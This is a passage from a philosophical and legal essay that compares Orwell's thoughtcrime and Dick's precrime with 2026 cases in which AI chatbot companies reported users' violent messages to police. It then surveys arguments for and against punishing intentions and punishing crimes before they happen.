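# Thought crime, predictive policing and AI systems that flag intentions

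## The story, the terms and the steps from a thought to a punishment

Companies that run AI chatbots scan their users' conversations for signs that someone means to hurt another person. Staff read what the scan flags, and the company sometimes tells the police. Critics call this the policing of thought crime, a term from George Orwell's novel *1984* (1949). They also compare it with Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report* (1956), in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Defenders reply that a company that reads a threat to kill should report it, as a neighbour would.

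A person types a plan to kill someone into a chatbot and does nothing else. The person has not bought a weapon, followed anyone or told another human being. People disagree about what others may do to that person, and about whether the company, the police or a court may do it.

According to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026), a 30-year-old woman in Florida was arrested in September 2026 over messages to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. She allegedly wrote that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office, and the next night that she had got a new gun. Anthropic alerted the police, and deputies arrested her at home. She told them she used Claude like a diary. She is charged with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison in Florida. Nobody has accused her of starting an attack.

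OpenAI had disclosed a similar practice in August 2025. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* includes a historian's joke about how much Stalin would have enjoyed it. Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer, thought the policy was an entirely predictable response to lawsuits that blamed the company for what unwell users did.

### Dick's story and Spielberg's film

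In Dick's story, a government agency named Precrime relies on three "precogs", severely disabled people who can see a week or two into the future. The agency keeps them strapped into chairs, and computers turn their babble into punched cards that name future offenders and their victims. The police then take the offender to a detention camp before the crime happens. John Anderton, who founded the agency, credits it with cutting felonies by 99.8 per cent, and the last murder was five years ago. He acknowledges the legal weakness to his new assistant, Witwer, saying "We're taking in individuals who have broken no law," and grants that in a sense they are innocent.

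The precogs seldom agree on everything, so the agency uses a rule from computing. If two machines give different answers, nobody can tell which is right, so a third breaks the tie. When two precogs agree, their version becomes the majority report and the police act on it. The third precog's version is the minority report, which goes into storage.

Then Anderton's own name appears on a card. The precogs predict that within a week he will kill Leopold Kaplan, a retired general he has never heard of. Anderton goes into hiding, gets back to the tapes and finds that one precog, Jerry, dissented. Jerry predicted that Anderton would learn of the prediction and decide against the killing. Kaplan obtains the same material and plans to read it out at an Army rally as proof that Precrime imprisons innocent people, which would help the Army recover the power it lost after a war. Anderton walks up to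 the platform and shoots him.

How could Jerry have been right about Anderton's change of mind and the majority still be right about the murder? In the last chapter Anderton explains that the three precogs had looked at three different futures, one after another:

- Donna's report came first. In it Anderton learns of Kaplan's plot against the agency and kills him.
- Jerry's report took Donna's as one of its facts. Anderton now knows that the police expect him to kill, cares most about his job and his freedom, and refrains.
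- Mike's report took Jerry's as one of its facts. Anderton now sees that by refraining he hands Kaplan the evidence to destroy Precrime, and he kills him after all.

Donna and Mike both predicted the general's death but agreed on little else, so the majority was, in Anderton's word, an "illusion". Each time Anderton learned the last prediction, he had a new reason to act, and the prediction went out of date. Mike's report held because no later report made it out of date.

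Anderton concludes that this can happen only to a police commissioner, since nobody else sees the cards. This defends the system less well than he thinks, because the other detainees never had the chance to falsify their predictions. His wife, Lisa, has already suggested that everyone in the camp might have changed course if the police had told them, and he answers only that it would have been too great a risk. Kaplan, who is killed minutes later, overstates the opposite case when he tells the crowd that every such prediction cancels itself.

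Steven Spielberg's 2002 film keeps the agency, the precogs and the accused police chief, but changes most of the rest. It moves the action to Washington in 2054. The precogs foresee only murders, and the police put the people they arrest into a coma and hold them indefinitely. Anderton searches for his minority report and finds that he has none. He also declines to kill his predicted victim, who then shoots himself. The villain is the agency's director, who once used its procedures to hide a murder of his own. When this comes out, the government closes Precrime and frees the prisoners. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Minority Report* concludes that the film "reverses the moral" of the story, because Dick's Anderton commits murder to save the system and Spielberg's Anderton brings it down. People who cite *Minority Report* as a warning against arresting people in advance can usually find support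 in the film's ending, but much less in the story's.

### Orwell's thoughtcrime

Winston Smith, the main character of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, lives in Oceania, a state totally controlled by a single Party. Early in the book he finds that he has filled half a page of his diary with the words "Down with Big Brother", a reference to the Party's leader. He is tempted to tear the page out but sees that it would make no difference. He would have been just as guilty if he had never picked up the pen, because he had already committed thoughtcrime, the Party's name for "the essential crime that contained all others in itself".

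Orwell's thoughtcrime differs from Dick's precrime. When the card comes up predicting that Anderton will kill Kaplan, Anderton has no wish to kill him and doesn't know who he is. Precrime punishes people for a future deed, even if they haven't yet thought of committing it. In Winston's case, dissenting thoughts, such as hatred of the ruler or doubt about doctrine, are enough for the Party to punish him, whether or not they would ever have led to a deed.

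One passage in the novel makes thoughtcrime sound like pre-crime. Winston reads in a forbidden book that Oceania has no law, and that its purges don't punish actual crimes but wipe out "persons who might perhaps commit a crime at some time in the future". This prediction specifies no victim or date, and the Party could make it about anybody whose opinions or instincts were wrong. It adds nothing to the charge of disloyalty, whereas in Dick's story the prediction is the only basis for the charge.

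### What the comparison runs together

Outside the novel, a thought crime is an offence that consists only of a belief, a desire, a fantasy or an intention that hasn't been acted on. A law against wishing the president dead would create one. Pre-crime is state action against a person because of a crime the state expects them to commit, whatever they are thinking. It can be punishment or prevention, and the difference is important.

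Prepunishment is punishing someone for a particular crime before it happens. The philosopher Christopher New invented the best-known example in the 1990s, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Prepunishment (Part One)* (2012) retells it. A man called Algy rings a traffic policeman and announces that he will break the speed limit on a remote Alaskan highway at 10.31 the next morning. No patrol can get there in time, and he will have left the jurisdiction before anyone can fine him, but he is willing to pay today. The policeman fines him, and the next morning Algy speeds. New sees nothing wrong with the fine. But his reasoning requires the speeding to happen, because the punishment is meant to balance a wrong, and if it prevented the crime there would be no wrong to balance.

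Preventive intervention is the use of restraint, surveillance, visits or offers of help to prevent harm rather than punish it. In a quarantine, for example, health officials confine a person with a dangerous infection without accusing them of anything.

Dick's detention camp is hard to classify as either prepunishment or quarantine. The foreseen crimes never take place, so on New's reasoning the camp cannot be prepunishment, although Philosophical Disquisitions describes the film's version that way. Witwer praises the agency for abolishing jails and fines. The old murder statutes are still in force, and when Anderton does kill someone, he faces life imprisonment and ends up in exile on another planet. These details make the camp look like quarantine, but Anderton says of the detainees, "We claim they're culpable," and quarantine doesn't imply blame.

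Predictive policing and referrals both come before anyone decides to punish or prevent. Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. A police department might have software rank city blocks by expected burglaries and send patrols to the top ten. The residents of those blocks need not have said or intended anything. A referral is a company's report of a user to the police on its own initiative, like Anthropic's report of the woman in Florida. It is based on something a particular person wrote, and the company can close an account but cannot arrest anybody.

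### The chain from intention to punishment

Eight steps lead from a thought to a punishment: intention, expression, detection, human assessment, referral, police action, charge and punishment. Another Florida case went through all eight in 2026. 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026) gives the details from the arrest warrant. A 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun. An automated system flagged the conversations, marking them as possibly dangerous before any human had judged them. OpenAI's reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI, which passed the material to the county sheriff. Detectives compared the chat logs with his text messages to the woman, judged the threat credible and arrested him on 29 May. Prosecutors charged him with stalking, with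 written threats to kill or injure, and with using a communications device to commit a felony.

He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with an electronic monitor for the first two, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, so he may have had no means of carrying out the plan. He had also kept calling and texting the woman from temporary numbers after she blocked him. His case shows how a thought typed into a chatbot can lead to punishment, but it doesn't settle the case of someone who only types.

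Set beside the two works of fiction, the chain looks like this:

| Step | Oceania | Precrime, in Dick's story | The two Florida cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The whole offence | Not needed | Inferred from messages |
| Expression | Not needed | Not needed | Messages to a chatbot |
| Detection | Telescreens, informers, Thought Police | Precogs and computers | Automated scan |
| Human assessment | Thought Police | An official picks out the relevant cards | Company reviewers, then police |
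| Referral | Denunciation, even by one's own children | None: the agency does its own detecting | Company to police |
| Police action | Arrest at night | Arrest before the deed | Arrest after a report |
| Charge | Usually no trial | None: no broken law | Written threats; in one case also stalking |
| Punishment | Death | Detention camp | Probation in one case; the other began in September |

The cases differ most plainly at the step of expression. Neither Winston nor Anderton had to tell anyone anything to become a suspect, whereas a chatbot company has only what the user wrote and cannot detect a would-be killer who keeps quiet. This somewhat weakens the charge of mind-reading, though it may not comfort a user who thought her chat was as private as a diary.

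Detection differs almost as much. A precog's card names a victim and a crime, while a flag marks a conversation for review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that its automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance", so the company has people read the conversation in context. In Dick's story an official also goes through the cards, but only to decide which ones concern the agency, and nobody asks whether they are true.

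The fictional precedent for a private party that informs on someone is in Orwell rather than Dick. The children of Winston's neighbours belong to a youth league called the Spies, and almost every week a newspaper runs a story about a "child hero" who has denounced his parents. Critics who worry about companies as informers have a better comparison in these children than in Precrime, which is entirely a government department. But the children report unorthodox opinions, while OpenAI describes its referrals as a response to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

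Charging also differs from the fiction, at least on paper, because both Florida defendants faced charges for things they had allegedly already done. A critic can fairly answer that the police acted because they feared what would happen next, and used the threat statute because it was available. A case in Sydney shows how closely an alleged past act and a feared future one can be linked. Police there charged a 29-year-old man in October 2026 over an alleged plan, discussed with Claude, to attack a childcare centre near his home. Singh (2026), in *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*, reported that prosecutors warned of a "catastrophic" risk if the court released him, and he stayed in custody. Unlike anyone in Dick's camp, he will have a charge to answer, but the prosecutors argued for holding him until then because of what he might do.

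## Why punishing a mere thought is held to be wrong

Criminal lawyers have an old Latin maxim, *cogitationis poenam nemo patitur*, which means "nobody suffers a penalty for a thought". It rules out every thought crime, even a firm intention to kill. Theorists who disagree about most other questions of punishment accept the maxim, but they have found it much harder to explain why it is true.

In *Mental Privacy* (2020), the philosopher Jordan Wallace-Wolf gives an example that closely resembles a chatbot log. A man in a restaurant writes on a paper napkin that he intends to attack a particular person with brass knuckles, and why. He leaves the napkin behind, and the server reads it and gives it to the police. They now have good evidence of his intention, but under the maxim no court can convict him.

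The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought that if the law punished every improper thought, "all mankind would be criminals". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart added that a hunt for mere intentions would mean vast intrusions on privacy. *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), by Gabriel Mendlow, argues that these reasons don't rule out punishing some thoughts. Life would also be intolerable if the law punished every unkind act, yet legislators still punish the serious ones. They could likewise punish only the rare thought that is dangerous, wicked and provable. Mendlow therefore tests the rule against punishing thought on a hard case, a settled intention to kill.

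### Harm, blame and proof

John Stuart Mill held that the state may use its power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. If mere thoughts are more or less harmless, punishing them breaks Mill's rule. This argument works well for fantasies but less well for intentions. R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, points out that a fantasy can be complete inside someone's head, whereas an intention fails unless the person acts. Someone who wants an enemy dead may do nothing about it for forty years, but intending to kill him commits a person to watching for a chance, taking it and doing nothing that would spoil it. People also tend to stick with decisions they have invested in, and to remember their reasons as better than they were. Mendlow concludes that a lethal intention, in a competent person with the means to kill, can be as dangerous as reckless driving or keeping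 explosives, both of which states punish.

He gives no figures for how many people who intend to kill go on to try, so the comparison is plausible but unproven. The condition about means also matters, because if the Florida analyst really owned no guns, his intention was less dangerous than it sounded.

Another defence of the maxim is that the law should punish only culpable wrongs, meaning those for which a person deserves blame. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that someone who merely intends a crime is not yet culpable, because he can still cancel the risk by changing his mind. He becomes culpable when he unleashes a risk that he no longer fully controls. Mendlow objects that a person who gets hold of nuclear launch codes fully controls the risk, but the public may still condemn him.

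Mendlow thinks that risk is probably the smaller part of the wrong of intending a crime. If you discovered that a colleague intended to kill you but was too incompetent to do it, you would resent him and demand that he drop the plan and apologise. If an intention could never wrong anybody, you would have no standing to make those demands, and could only think less of his character. Mendlow grants that planning a crime is less wicked than committing it, but a plan to murder may still be worse than shoplifting.

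The moral philosopher George Sher takes the opposite view in his article "A Wild West of the Mind" (2019). Schauer (2021), in *Freedom of Thought?*, quotes his conclusion that within the purely mental realm "no thoughts or attitudes are either forbidden or required". If Sher is right, the maxim needs no further defence, because there is nothing in a thought for the state to condemn. The colleague is a problem for this view because, taken literally, it makes the plan to kill you morally neutral until the colleague acts on it. A defender could say that what you feel is fear, and that you may protect yourself, for instance by locking your door, without accusing the colleague of anything. But that doesn't explain why you would expect an apology.

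The third common defence is about proof. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that no earthly court "can search the heart", and so it cannot punish what it cannot know. Most later writers take him to mean that prosecutors can never prove an intention until the person has begun to carry it out. If he meant only intentions that people keep secret, the point is true but trivial, since courts cannot punish secret acts either.

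Mendlow's counterexample is the US federal crime of carjacking with intent to cause death. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who is willing to kill if necessary has this intent, even if he hopes to hurt nobody. Prosecutors need not show that he did anything to prepare for a killing. In that case, the proof seems to have come entirely from an accomplice's account of the plan, which was to steal the cars without harming anyone but to use a gun if a driver made trouble. Under the rules of evidence, a confession or a diary entry would have served equally well. Words can be better evidence of intent than deeds. Mendlow borrows an example from the legal scholar Glanville Williams, in which a man fills his pipe beside a haystack and strikes a match. Nobody watching can tell whether he means to smoke or to burn the hay, but a believable confession would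 settle the question.

Mendlow accepts that a bare intention is usually hard to prove, and that police who had to prove one would rely on confessions, which invites abuse. These are good reasons for legislators never to make a thought a crime. But he compares them to the argument that torture produces unreliable information, which is a reason not to torture but leaves out the wrong done to the victim. Mendlow is looking for the complaint that someone punished for a thought could make on his own behalf.

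It can also become easier to prove what someone was thinking. Adam Kolber's *Two Views of First Amendment Thought Privacy* (2016) describes a 2012 experiment in which researchers decoded words in real time as people spelled them silently in a brain scanner. A chat log requires no scanner, although a reader still needs some reason to believe the writer.

### Time for a change of mind

Duff thinks that a state should treat its citizens as people who can respond to reasons. Someone who intends a crime but has not begun to carry it out may still change his mind, and the law should leave him a *locus poenitentiae*, a chance to repent. A police officer may warn him or remind him of the penalty, but punishing him at this stage treats him as someone who cannot be persuaded. This argument does not depend on thoughts being harmless or hard to prove.

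Mendlow objects that Duff assumes what he needs to show. If intending to kill is already a serious wrong, the man has committed it and can no longer avoid it. The philosopher of criminal law Douglas Husak imagines friends who have tried for years to talk a man out of a violent plan. Duff would still give that man the benefit of the doubt until he reaches for his gun. Wallace-Wolf adds that even someone about to swing his brass knuckles could stop at the last second, so Duff's reasoning seems to rule out punishing many attempts as well. Duff replies that such a person is by then committed to the crime, but an intention is also a commitment.

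### Why the state may not force a mind

In Mendlow's view, punishing a thought is wrong because it is an indirect form of mind control. His argument has two premises:

1. People have a right of mental integrity, a right to be free from direct and forcible interference with their minds. The state violates it whenever it forces a thought out of someone merely because the thought is wrong.
2. The state may punish something only if it may, in principle, also use force to stop it merely because it is wrong. Mendlow calls this the Enforceability Constraint.
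3. Therefore the state may not punish people for their thoughts.

Mendlow thinks the police would violate a person's right of mental integrity if they used a device to remove his murderous intention merely because it was wicked, even if the device detected such intentions reliably and did him no other harm. He finds the same idea in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on the private possession of obscene material. The Court said that the whole American constitutional tradition was opposed to letting the government "control men's minds".

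The Enforceability Constraint describes ordinary police practice. An officer who finds a man illegally selling loose cigarettes can take them from him as well as charge him. The words "in principle" allow for cases where stopping a crime would take too much force. Mendlow imagines a chemist making methamphetamine in a treehouse, whom the police could stop only by felling the tree and paralysing him. They may not do that, but only because he has a right not to be paralysed. He has no right to make the drug, so the state may still punish him for making it.

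Mendlow links punishment to force by arguing that both can violate the same right. Suppose you have a right to do something, and officers would violate it if they stopped you merely because they thought it wrong. If they let you finish and then imprison you for the same reason, they violate that right indirectly.

One worry is that this argument would also rule out punishing most serious crimes, since they include a mental element. Murder, for instance, usually requires an intention. Mendlow replies that the law punishes the killing as a whole, of which the intention is only a part. His *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* (2020) develops this reply, arguing that the proper target of punishment is always the criminal action, never the offender's state of mind treated as a separate wrong. He thinks that accepting this view would change how courts punish attempts, hate crimes and terrorism.

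The weakest part of the argument is the contrast between mind and body. Officers may drag a bomb-maker out of his workshop merely because he is committing a crime, so the argument must explain why they may not interfere with his mind for the same reason. Mendlow says he can offer only the beginning of an answer. He suspects that people's thoughts make them who they are far more than their actions do. He also leaves open why the state may use force to stop crimes at all, though Mendlow (2026) lists a forthcoming paper on the state's power to prevent crime.

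### Stopping a danger is a different matter

Mendlow does not think the right of mental integrity is absolute. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed a state to medicate a mentally ill prisoner against his will if he was dangerous and the treatment was in his medical interest. Mendlow goes further and imagines a terrorist about to set off a bomb, with the police too far away to grab him. He thinks the police may throw a stun grenade, even though it would disrupt the man's intention along with his other thoughts. They are justified because people are about to die, and would be even if the man were blameless.

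Mendlow repeats this qualification in *May the State Punish What It May Not Prevent?* (2020), a reply to a critic. He distinguishes disrupting a mental state because it is criminally wrong, which he thinks the state may never do, from disrupting it because it threatens imminent harm. The same act can be permissible for one reason and not for another. For example, an officer may cause a gunman agonising pain to make him drop his weapon, but no judge may impose the same pain as a sentence.

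Mendlow even sees no barrier in principle to detaining people on the basis of their thoughts alone, if nothing else would protect the public. He doubts that any state could ever show this, because it would have to rule out every less intrusive way of removing the danger.

Under this exception, the reason for the detention affects how long it can last. If danger is the only ground, the state has to release the person when the danger passes, whereas a prison sentence for the thought could continue long after he had given up the plan. This difference is a reply to critics who might say that the exception restores much of the power the rule denies the state, since a person in a locked room may not care whether the state calls it punishment or prevention.

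### Doubts about the link between force and punishment

Kiel Brennan-Marquez (2019), in *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish*, accepts that force and punishment are linked but thinks Mendlow has the link backwards. In Brennan-Marquez's view, the state may forcibly stop only what it may also punish, but it may punish some things that it may not forcibly stop. If he is right, the wrongness of mind control does not show that punishing thought is wrong, because a state might lack the authority to erase an intention but still have the authority to imprison someone for it.

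Brennan-Marquez's counterexample is the offence of being under the influence of drugs. An officer can confiscate the drugs beforehand, but once someone has taken them, the only way to stop the offence at once would be to sober the person up by force. Mendlow calls the example dubious. He also complains that Brennan-Marquez never answers the moral argument that a state cannot respect someone's right to do something by letting him do it and then imprisoning him for it. The complaint seems fair, because reversing the link does not explain how the later punishment could respect the right.

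Brennan-Marquez also warns that Mendlow's principle would greatly expand state power by letting the state directly control any activity it may punish. This worry is easier to answer, because police already interrupt crimes in progress and Mendlow's principle leaves the ordinary limits on force in place. For example, an officer allowed to take the cigarettes would still be barred from putting the seller in a chokehold.

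Wallace-Wolf's counterexample of failing to file a tax return is more damaging. The state punishes people for this, but the police may not intimidate or hypnotise them into filing. Mendlow could say that the obstacle in the treehouse chemist's case was the man's right not to be paralysed. But the police could make someone file a tax return only by forcing the person's will, which the right of mental integrity is supposed to rule out. Mendlow must then either reject punishment for failing to file or admit an exception to the Enforceability Constraint. If he admits one, he needs to explain why thoughts are not another.

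Wallace-Wolf also doubts that mental integrity is the deepest reason for the maxim. He argues that a tax on unpatriotic thoughts would be wrong even though people could keep any thought they were willing to pay for. Schauer sees no profound difference between punishing people for a thought and burdening that thought in some other way, or even between punishing them and persuading them very effectively. Mendlow therefore needs to explain what is special about punishment. He calls it the most severe form of sanction and censure but does not develop the point.

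### Intentions as part of thinking

Wallace-Wolf starts his own account by asking why the law should not punish at least some criminal intentions while protecting beliefs. Beliefs have an obvious claim to protection under free-speech law, because people exchange them and test them against each other. An intention to hit someone with brass knuckles adds nothing to public debate and aims at an act rather than the truth.

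He argues, also in Wallace-Wolf (2021), *Think Again*, that the maxim is right to cover both, because people have a fundamental interest in thinking and forming intentions is part of thinking. For example, a skydiver at the open door who judges that now is the time to jump, but forms no intention to jump, makes the familiar reasoning mistake of failing to follow her own best judgement. The intention would complete her thinking about what to do, and the jump would only carry it out.

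From this he argues that punishing an intention interferes with thought in a way that punishing an act does not. A man who wonders whether to attack his enemy can weigh the penalty for assault like any other consequence and decide against it. But if concluding "I will attack him" is itself a crime, the only sure way to avoid it is not to consider the question.

The man could still consider the question and answer no because he fears the penalty for the intention. Wallace-Wolf compares this to taking a pill that blocks an illegal belief. The man would not have decided whether the attack was worth making, because his answer would depend on the penalty for answering yes.

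The argument is strongest for questions that reasonable people need to think through, such as whether to break an unjust law. It is weaker for murder. Most people can think about murder without any real risk of deciding to commit it, so a law against firm intentions to kill would discourage little thinking worth protecting. Wallace-Wolf wants immunity for every intention, and for the worst ones he has to defend it by appealing to the value of thinking even when it goes badly wrong.

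### When someone puts the intention into words

Writing a plan on a napkin makes the intention easier to prove. For anyone who bases the maxim on the difficulty of proof, that may remove the objection to punishment, provided the words are clear and the writer is believable. Husak comes close to accepting this, saying that he knows of no principled reason why punishment would be undeserved where there is overwhelming evidence that someone firmly intends a crime. People who worry that chatbots will lead to thought crimes have most to fear from this position, because a chat log can supply the evidence.

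Duff would let a police officer visit the man with the napkin, warn him and try to change his mind, but would not let the state punish him until he embarks on the attack.

Mendlow holds that the man's intention is as immune from punishment after he writes it down as it was before. The napkin is evidence only of something the state may not punish. But Mendlow also says that the police may question the man, watch him, follow him and stand ready to stop him without violating his mental integrity. His argument therefore gives little support to people who object to referrals as such, and bears more on what prosecutors do afterwards. Sending a message is an act, and the state may have its own reasons to punish it, as it does under laws against threats. But if punishment must always target the act, the sentence for a threat should reflect how bad the threat was, without adding anything for the killing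 the writer had in mind.

Wallace-Wolf would also protect the man with the napkin from punishment until his first step towards the attack. But he objects to prying too. He argues that people need to think by themselves before they think with others, so reading someone's diary uninvited wrongs them even if the entries are harmless. If a chat with Claude can serve as a diary, as the woman in Florida said hers did, his argument counts against scanning it, whether or not anyone is punished.

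Sher exempts only what is purely mental from moral prohibition. On his view, nobody may blame a man for intending to kill, but others may judge what he does with the intention, including telling people about it. A man who sends his plan to the intended victim has plainly done something to her, but it is much less clear what he has done if he types the same words into a chatbot and expects nobody to read them.

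## Whether a crime could be punished before it happens

A prosecutor who accepts that the law may not punish the man with the napkin for his intention could instead charge him with the assault itself, a day before it happens. The written plan would serve only as evidence of what he is going to do. He would be punished for an ordinary assault rather than for a thought, but the punishment would come before the crime.

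Christopher New's *Time and Punishment* (1992) defends punishing a crime before it happens. In his example, Algy is punished today for speeding on an Alaskan highway tomorrow. New stipulates, in wording quoted by Tomlin's *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?* (2015), that Algy and Ben, the policeman, both know that Algy intends to speed, will keep intending to, and will do it.

New held that Ben is fining Algy for speeding, not for planning to speed. As Philosophical Disquisitions explains, New lets Ben impose the ordinary speeding fine and enter speeding on Algy's record. Ryan Lake's *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment* (2010) removes the intention from the example, so that Algy has no plan to speed but Ben knows he will. New's reasons for the fine are just as strong in this case, since Algy will deserve it and Ben will have no later chance to collect it.

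New also had to explain why Ben is not punishing an innocent man. He distinguished people who will never commit the offence from people who have not committed it yet, and thought that justice rules out punishment only for the first group. On this view, punishment can come before or after the offence, just as a customer can pay for a television before or after the shop delivers it. Courts convict people of past crimes on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which falls short of certainty, and New saw no reason to require stronger proof of future crimes. He granted that nobody can meet even that standard now, and perhaps nobody ever will. But he suggested that, apart from the lack of foreknowledge, "there is no deeper moral objection" (quoted in Milevski, 2014, *The Utilitarian Justification of Prepunishment*).

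Buying a television is an awkward comparison, because a customer who has paid is entitled to the goods and Algy is not entitled to speed. New replied that the customer's right comes from a contract with the shop, and that Algy has no such contract with the state.

### The chance to stay innocent

Saul Smilansky answered New in *The Time to Punish* (1994). He accepted for the sake of argument that Ben's evidence is as good as any court's, but objected that Algy can still decide, even at the last minute, to keep to the speed limit, and that Ben must respect him as someone capable of doing so. Smilansky called the time Algy has left to decide a "window of moral opportunity", a phrase Greene quotes in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* (2022). Duff's chance to repent is a similar idea, but Smilansky extends the chance even to people who will not take it.

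New replied in 1995 that such a chance is worth giving only if we don't know what the person will do with it. If Ben knows that Algy will speed, he gains nothing by waiting, and he shows Algy enough respect by taking him at his word. New compared the fine to a medal given in advance. Japanese commanders could have decorated kamikaze pilots before take-off without insulting anybody if they had known the pilots would carry out their missions. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) points out that people may reasonably set a higher standard for harming someone than for rewarding him, in which case the comparison with medals doesn't justify the fine.

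New's reply also depends on Algy being certain to speed in his example. If Algy had a one in twenty chance of changing his mind, Ben would have a reason to wait, because he might otherwise fine a man who never speeds. New may be right about Algy, but Smilansky's reason for waiting applies to any policeman who is very confident but not certain.

Daniel Statman's *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck* (1997) traces New's view to a position on moral luck, the problem of whether things outside people's control can affect how much blame they deserve. Suppose two equally drunk drivers go home by the same road, and a child runs out in front of one of them. Someone who rejects moral luck blames both drivers equally. By similar reasoning, Algy is already the kind of man who will speed on the highway, and only an accident of timing has kept him from reaching it yet.

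Statman thinks that this removes the apparent paradox, but that New should have taken the argument further. If bad character is enough for blame, the state could punish people before they have formed any intention. Tomlin adds that it could punish someone who would commit murder in certain circumstances but will never face them. He doubts that this still counts as prepunishment, because the future crime is now only evidence of the person's present character. Such punishment would reach further than punishment for thought crime, which requires a person to have thought something. Statman himself rejected prepunishment because he thought people know too little to practise it.

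### Free will and the intention already formed

Smilansky returned to the subject in *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007), this time to challenge compatibilism. Compatibilists think that people can act freely and deserve blame even if determinism is true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every choice. Smilansky asked them to imagine that determinism is true and that the police can predict everything. The police know that a woman will commit a crime next week, freely in the compatibilist's sense, and will deserve punishment for it. They have no need to wait in case she changes her mind, because they know she won't. Smilansky concluded that compatibilists have no strong objection of principle to punishing her now. He took this as a reason to doubt compatibilism, since prepunishment is wrong by common-sense standards.

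Beebee (2008) replied in *Smilansky's alleged refutation of compatibilism* that the problem comes from perfect prediction and not from determinism. Suppose that nothing fixes people's choices in advance, but the police own a time machine. They travel to next week, watch Smith commit a crime, come back and punish him. They have no more reason to wait for Smith to act than for the woman in Smilansky's example to act. Smilansky answered that in a determined world "the crime, in a sense, is already there", which would make prediction irrelevant. Wiśniewski (2009) objected in *Free Will and Preactions* that the police would still need perfect predictions to find out whether the crime was there.

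Beebee also doubted that common sense is so clearly against prepunishment. Conspiracy to murder is a crime, and the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to do anything to prepare for an intended act of terrorism. Many people approve of such laws, even though a conspirator may still have time to back out.

An obvious answer is that these laws are not prepunishment, because they punish an intention the offender has already formed and what he has done to carry it out. Beebee rejects this as an account of why people support the laws. Beebee finds it more plausible that people support them to stop murders, and that prosecutors use the intention and preparations as evidence that a murder is likely. Beebee does not claim that people ought to see the laws this way. According to Shatsky's *Why Compatibilists cannot resist Prepunishment* (2013), Smilansky kept to the obvious answer and replied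 that a court holds conspirators responsible for the conspiracy, not for the murder in advance.

That answer avoids prepunishment but brings back the problem of thought crime. If the offence is the intention, and the preparations only prove it, then the state is punishing a thought, and every argument for the old maxim applies. The state avoids this only if the preparations are wrong in themselves, which is much easier to believe of building a bomb than of buying a kitchen knife. Beebee's reading avoids the difficulty, but it means punishing people for a murder that nobody has committed. Greene finds the same two worries behind disputes about attempted murder. Some people feel that punishing an intention and a small step borders on "thought crime", while others refuse to punish what a person merely would have done. The Florida prosecutors did not have to choose between these grounds for punishment,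 because they could charge both defendants with making written threats.

### Innocence and causes

In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* (2023), Alex Kaiserman concludes that nothing is wrong with prepunishment in principle. In his version of the example, there is no friendly bargain. Ben arrests Algy against his will and jails him for one night, knowing that nobody will be able to punish him later. In the morning Ben lets him go, and Algy speeds. A night in jail is also harder to see as a fee for permission to speed. Kaiserman then considers six objections.

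The first objection to punishing Algy before he speeds is that he is innocent. But he is going to speed, and his present intention to break the law is blameworthy, so he is innocent only in the sense that he has not sped yet. Kaiserman says that this merely repeats the question of why the punishment has to come after the crime. He doubts that people can deserve things only for what they have already done. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve a medal before he leaves, and if he backs out at the last minute, many would say that he never deserved it.

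One could also say that the army honours the soldier before he has earned it, expecting that he will. Tomlin describes a version of prepunishment that works in this way. The offender does not deserve the punishment yet, so the state treats him unjustly until he commits the crime. The state accepts this injustice because otherwise a guilty person would never be punished. But the state is then in the right only if the crime happens, which gives the police a reason to hope for a crime.

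Kaiserman also replies to Smilansky's point that Algy could still change his mind. Suppose Algy owns a time machine that he will never use. In some sense he could go back and undo his past speeding, but nobody would call it wrong to punish him for it. Kaiserman asks why an ability we know Algy won't use should protect him from punishment before an offence if it doesn't protect him afterwards.

The second objection is that the punishment might cause the crime. Suppose Jim jails Rosie for an assault she has not committed. She is so angry that she assaults him on her release, and he lets her go because she has already served her sentence. Kaiserman agrees that this is absurd if Jim could foresee the assault only by knowing that he would jail her, since nobody can sensibly deliberate about a decision whose outcome he already knows. But if an oracle tells Jim about the assault without telling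 him its cause, Kaiserman finds the story tragic but coherent. Tomlin's stricter rule allows prepunishment only if the crime will happen with or without it. This seems right, because Rosie would not have assaulted Jim if he had not jailed her. However, the rule does not rule out prepunishing Algy, who will speed in any case.

### Deterrence

The third objection is that the threat of prepunishment cannot deter anyone. A murderer about to pull the trigger can reason that if the police were going to punish him in advance, they would have done so already. To test this objection, Kaiserman divides the people who commit murder into four groups. He represents the size of each group with a letter, so the percentages here are only illustrative.

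| Group | Could the state convict them before the murder? | Could it convict them afterwards? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | No | 20% |
| 3 | No | Yes | 30% |
| 4 | No | No | 40% |

Algy belongs to the speeding equivalent of group 2. Suppose someone is thinking about murder and doesn't know which group he is in. If the state punishes only after a crime, his chance of punishment is 40 per cent, the combined share of groups 1 and 3. If the state also prepunishes group 2, and nobody else, his chance rises to 60 per cent.

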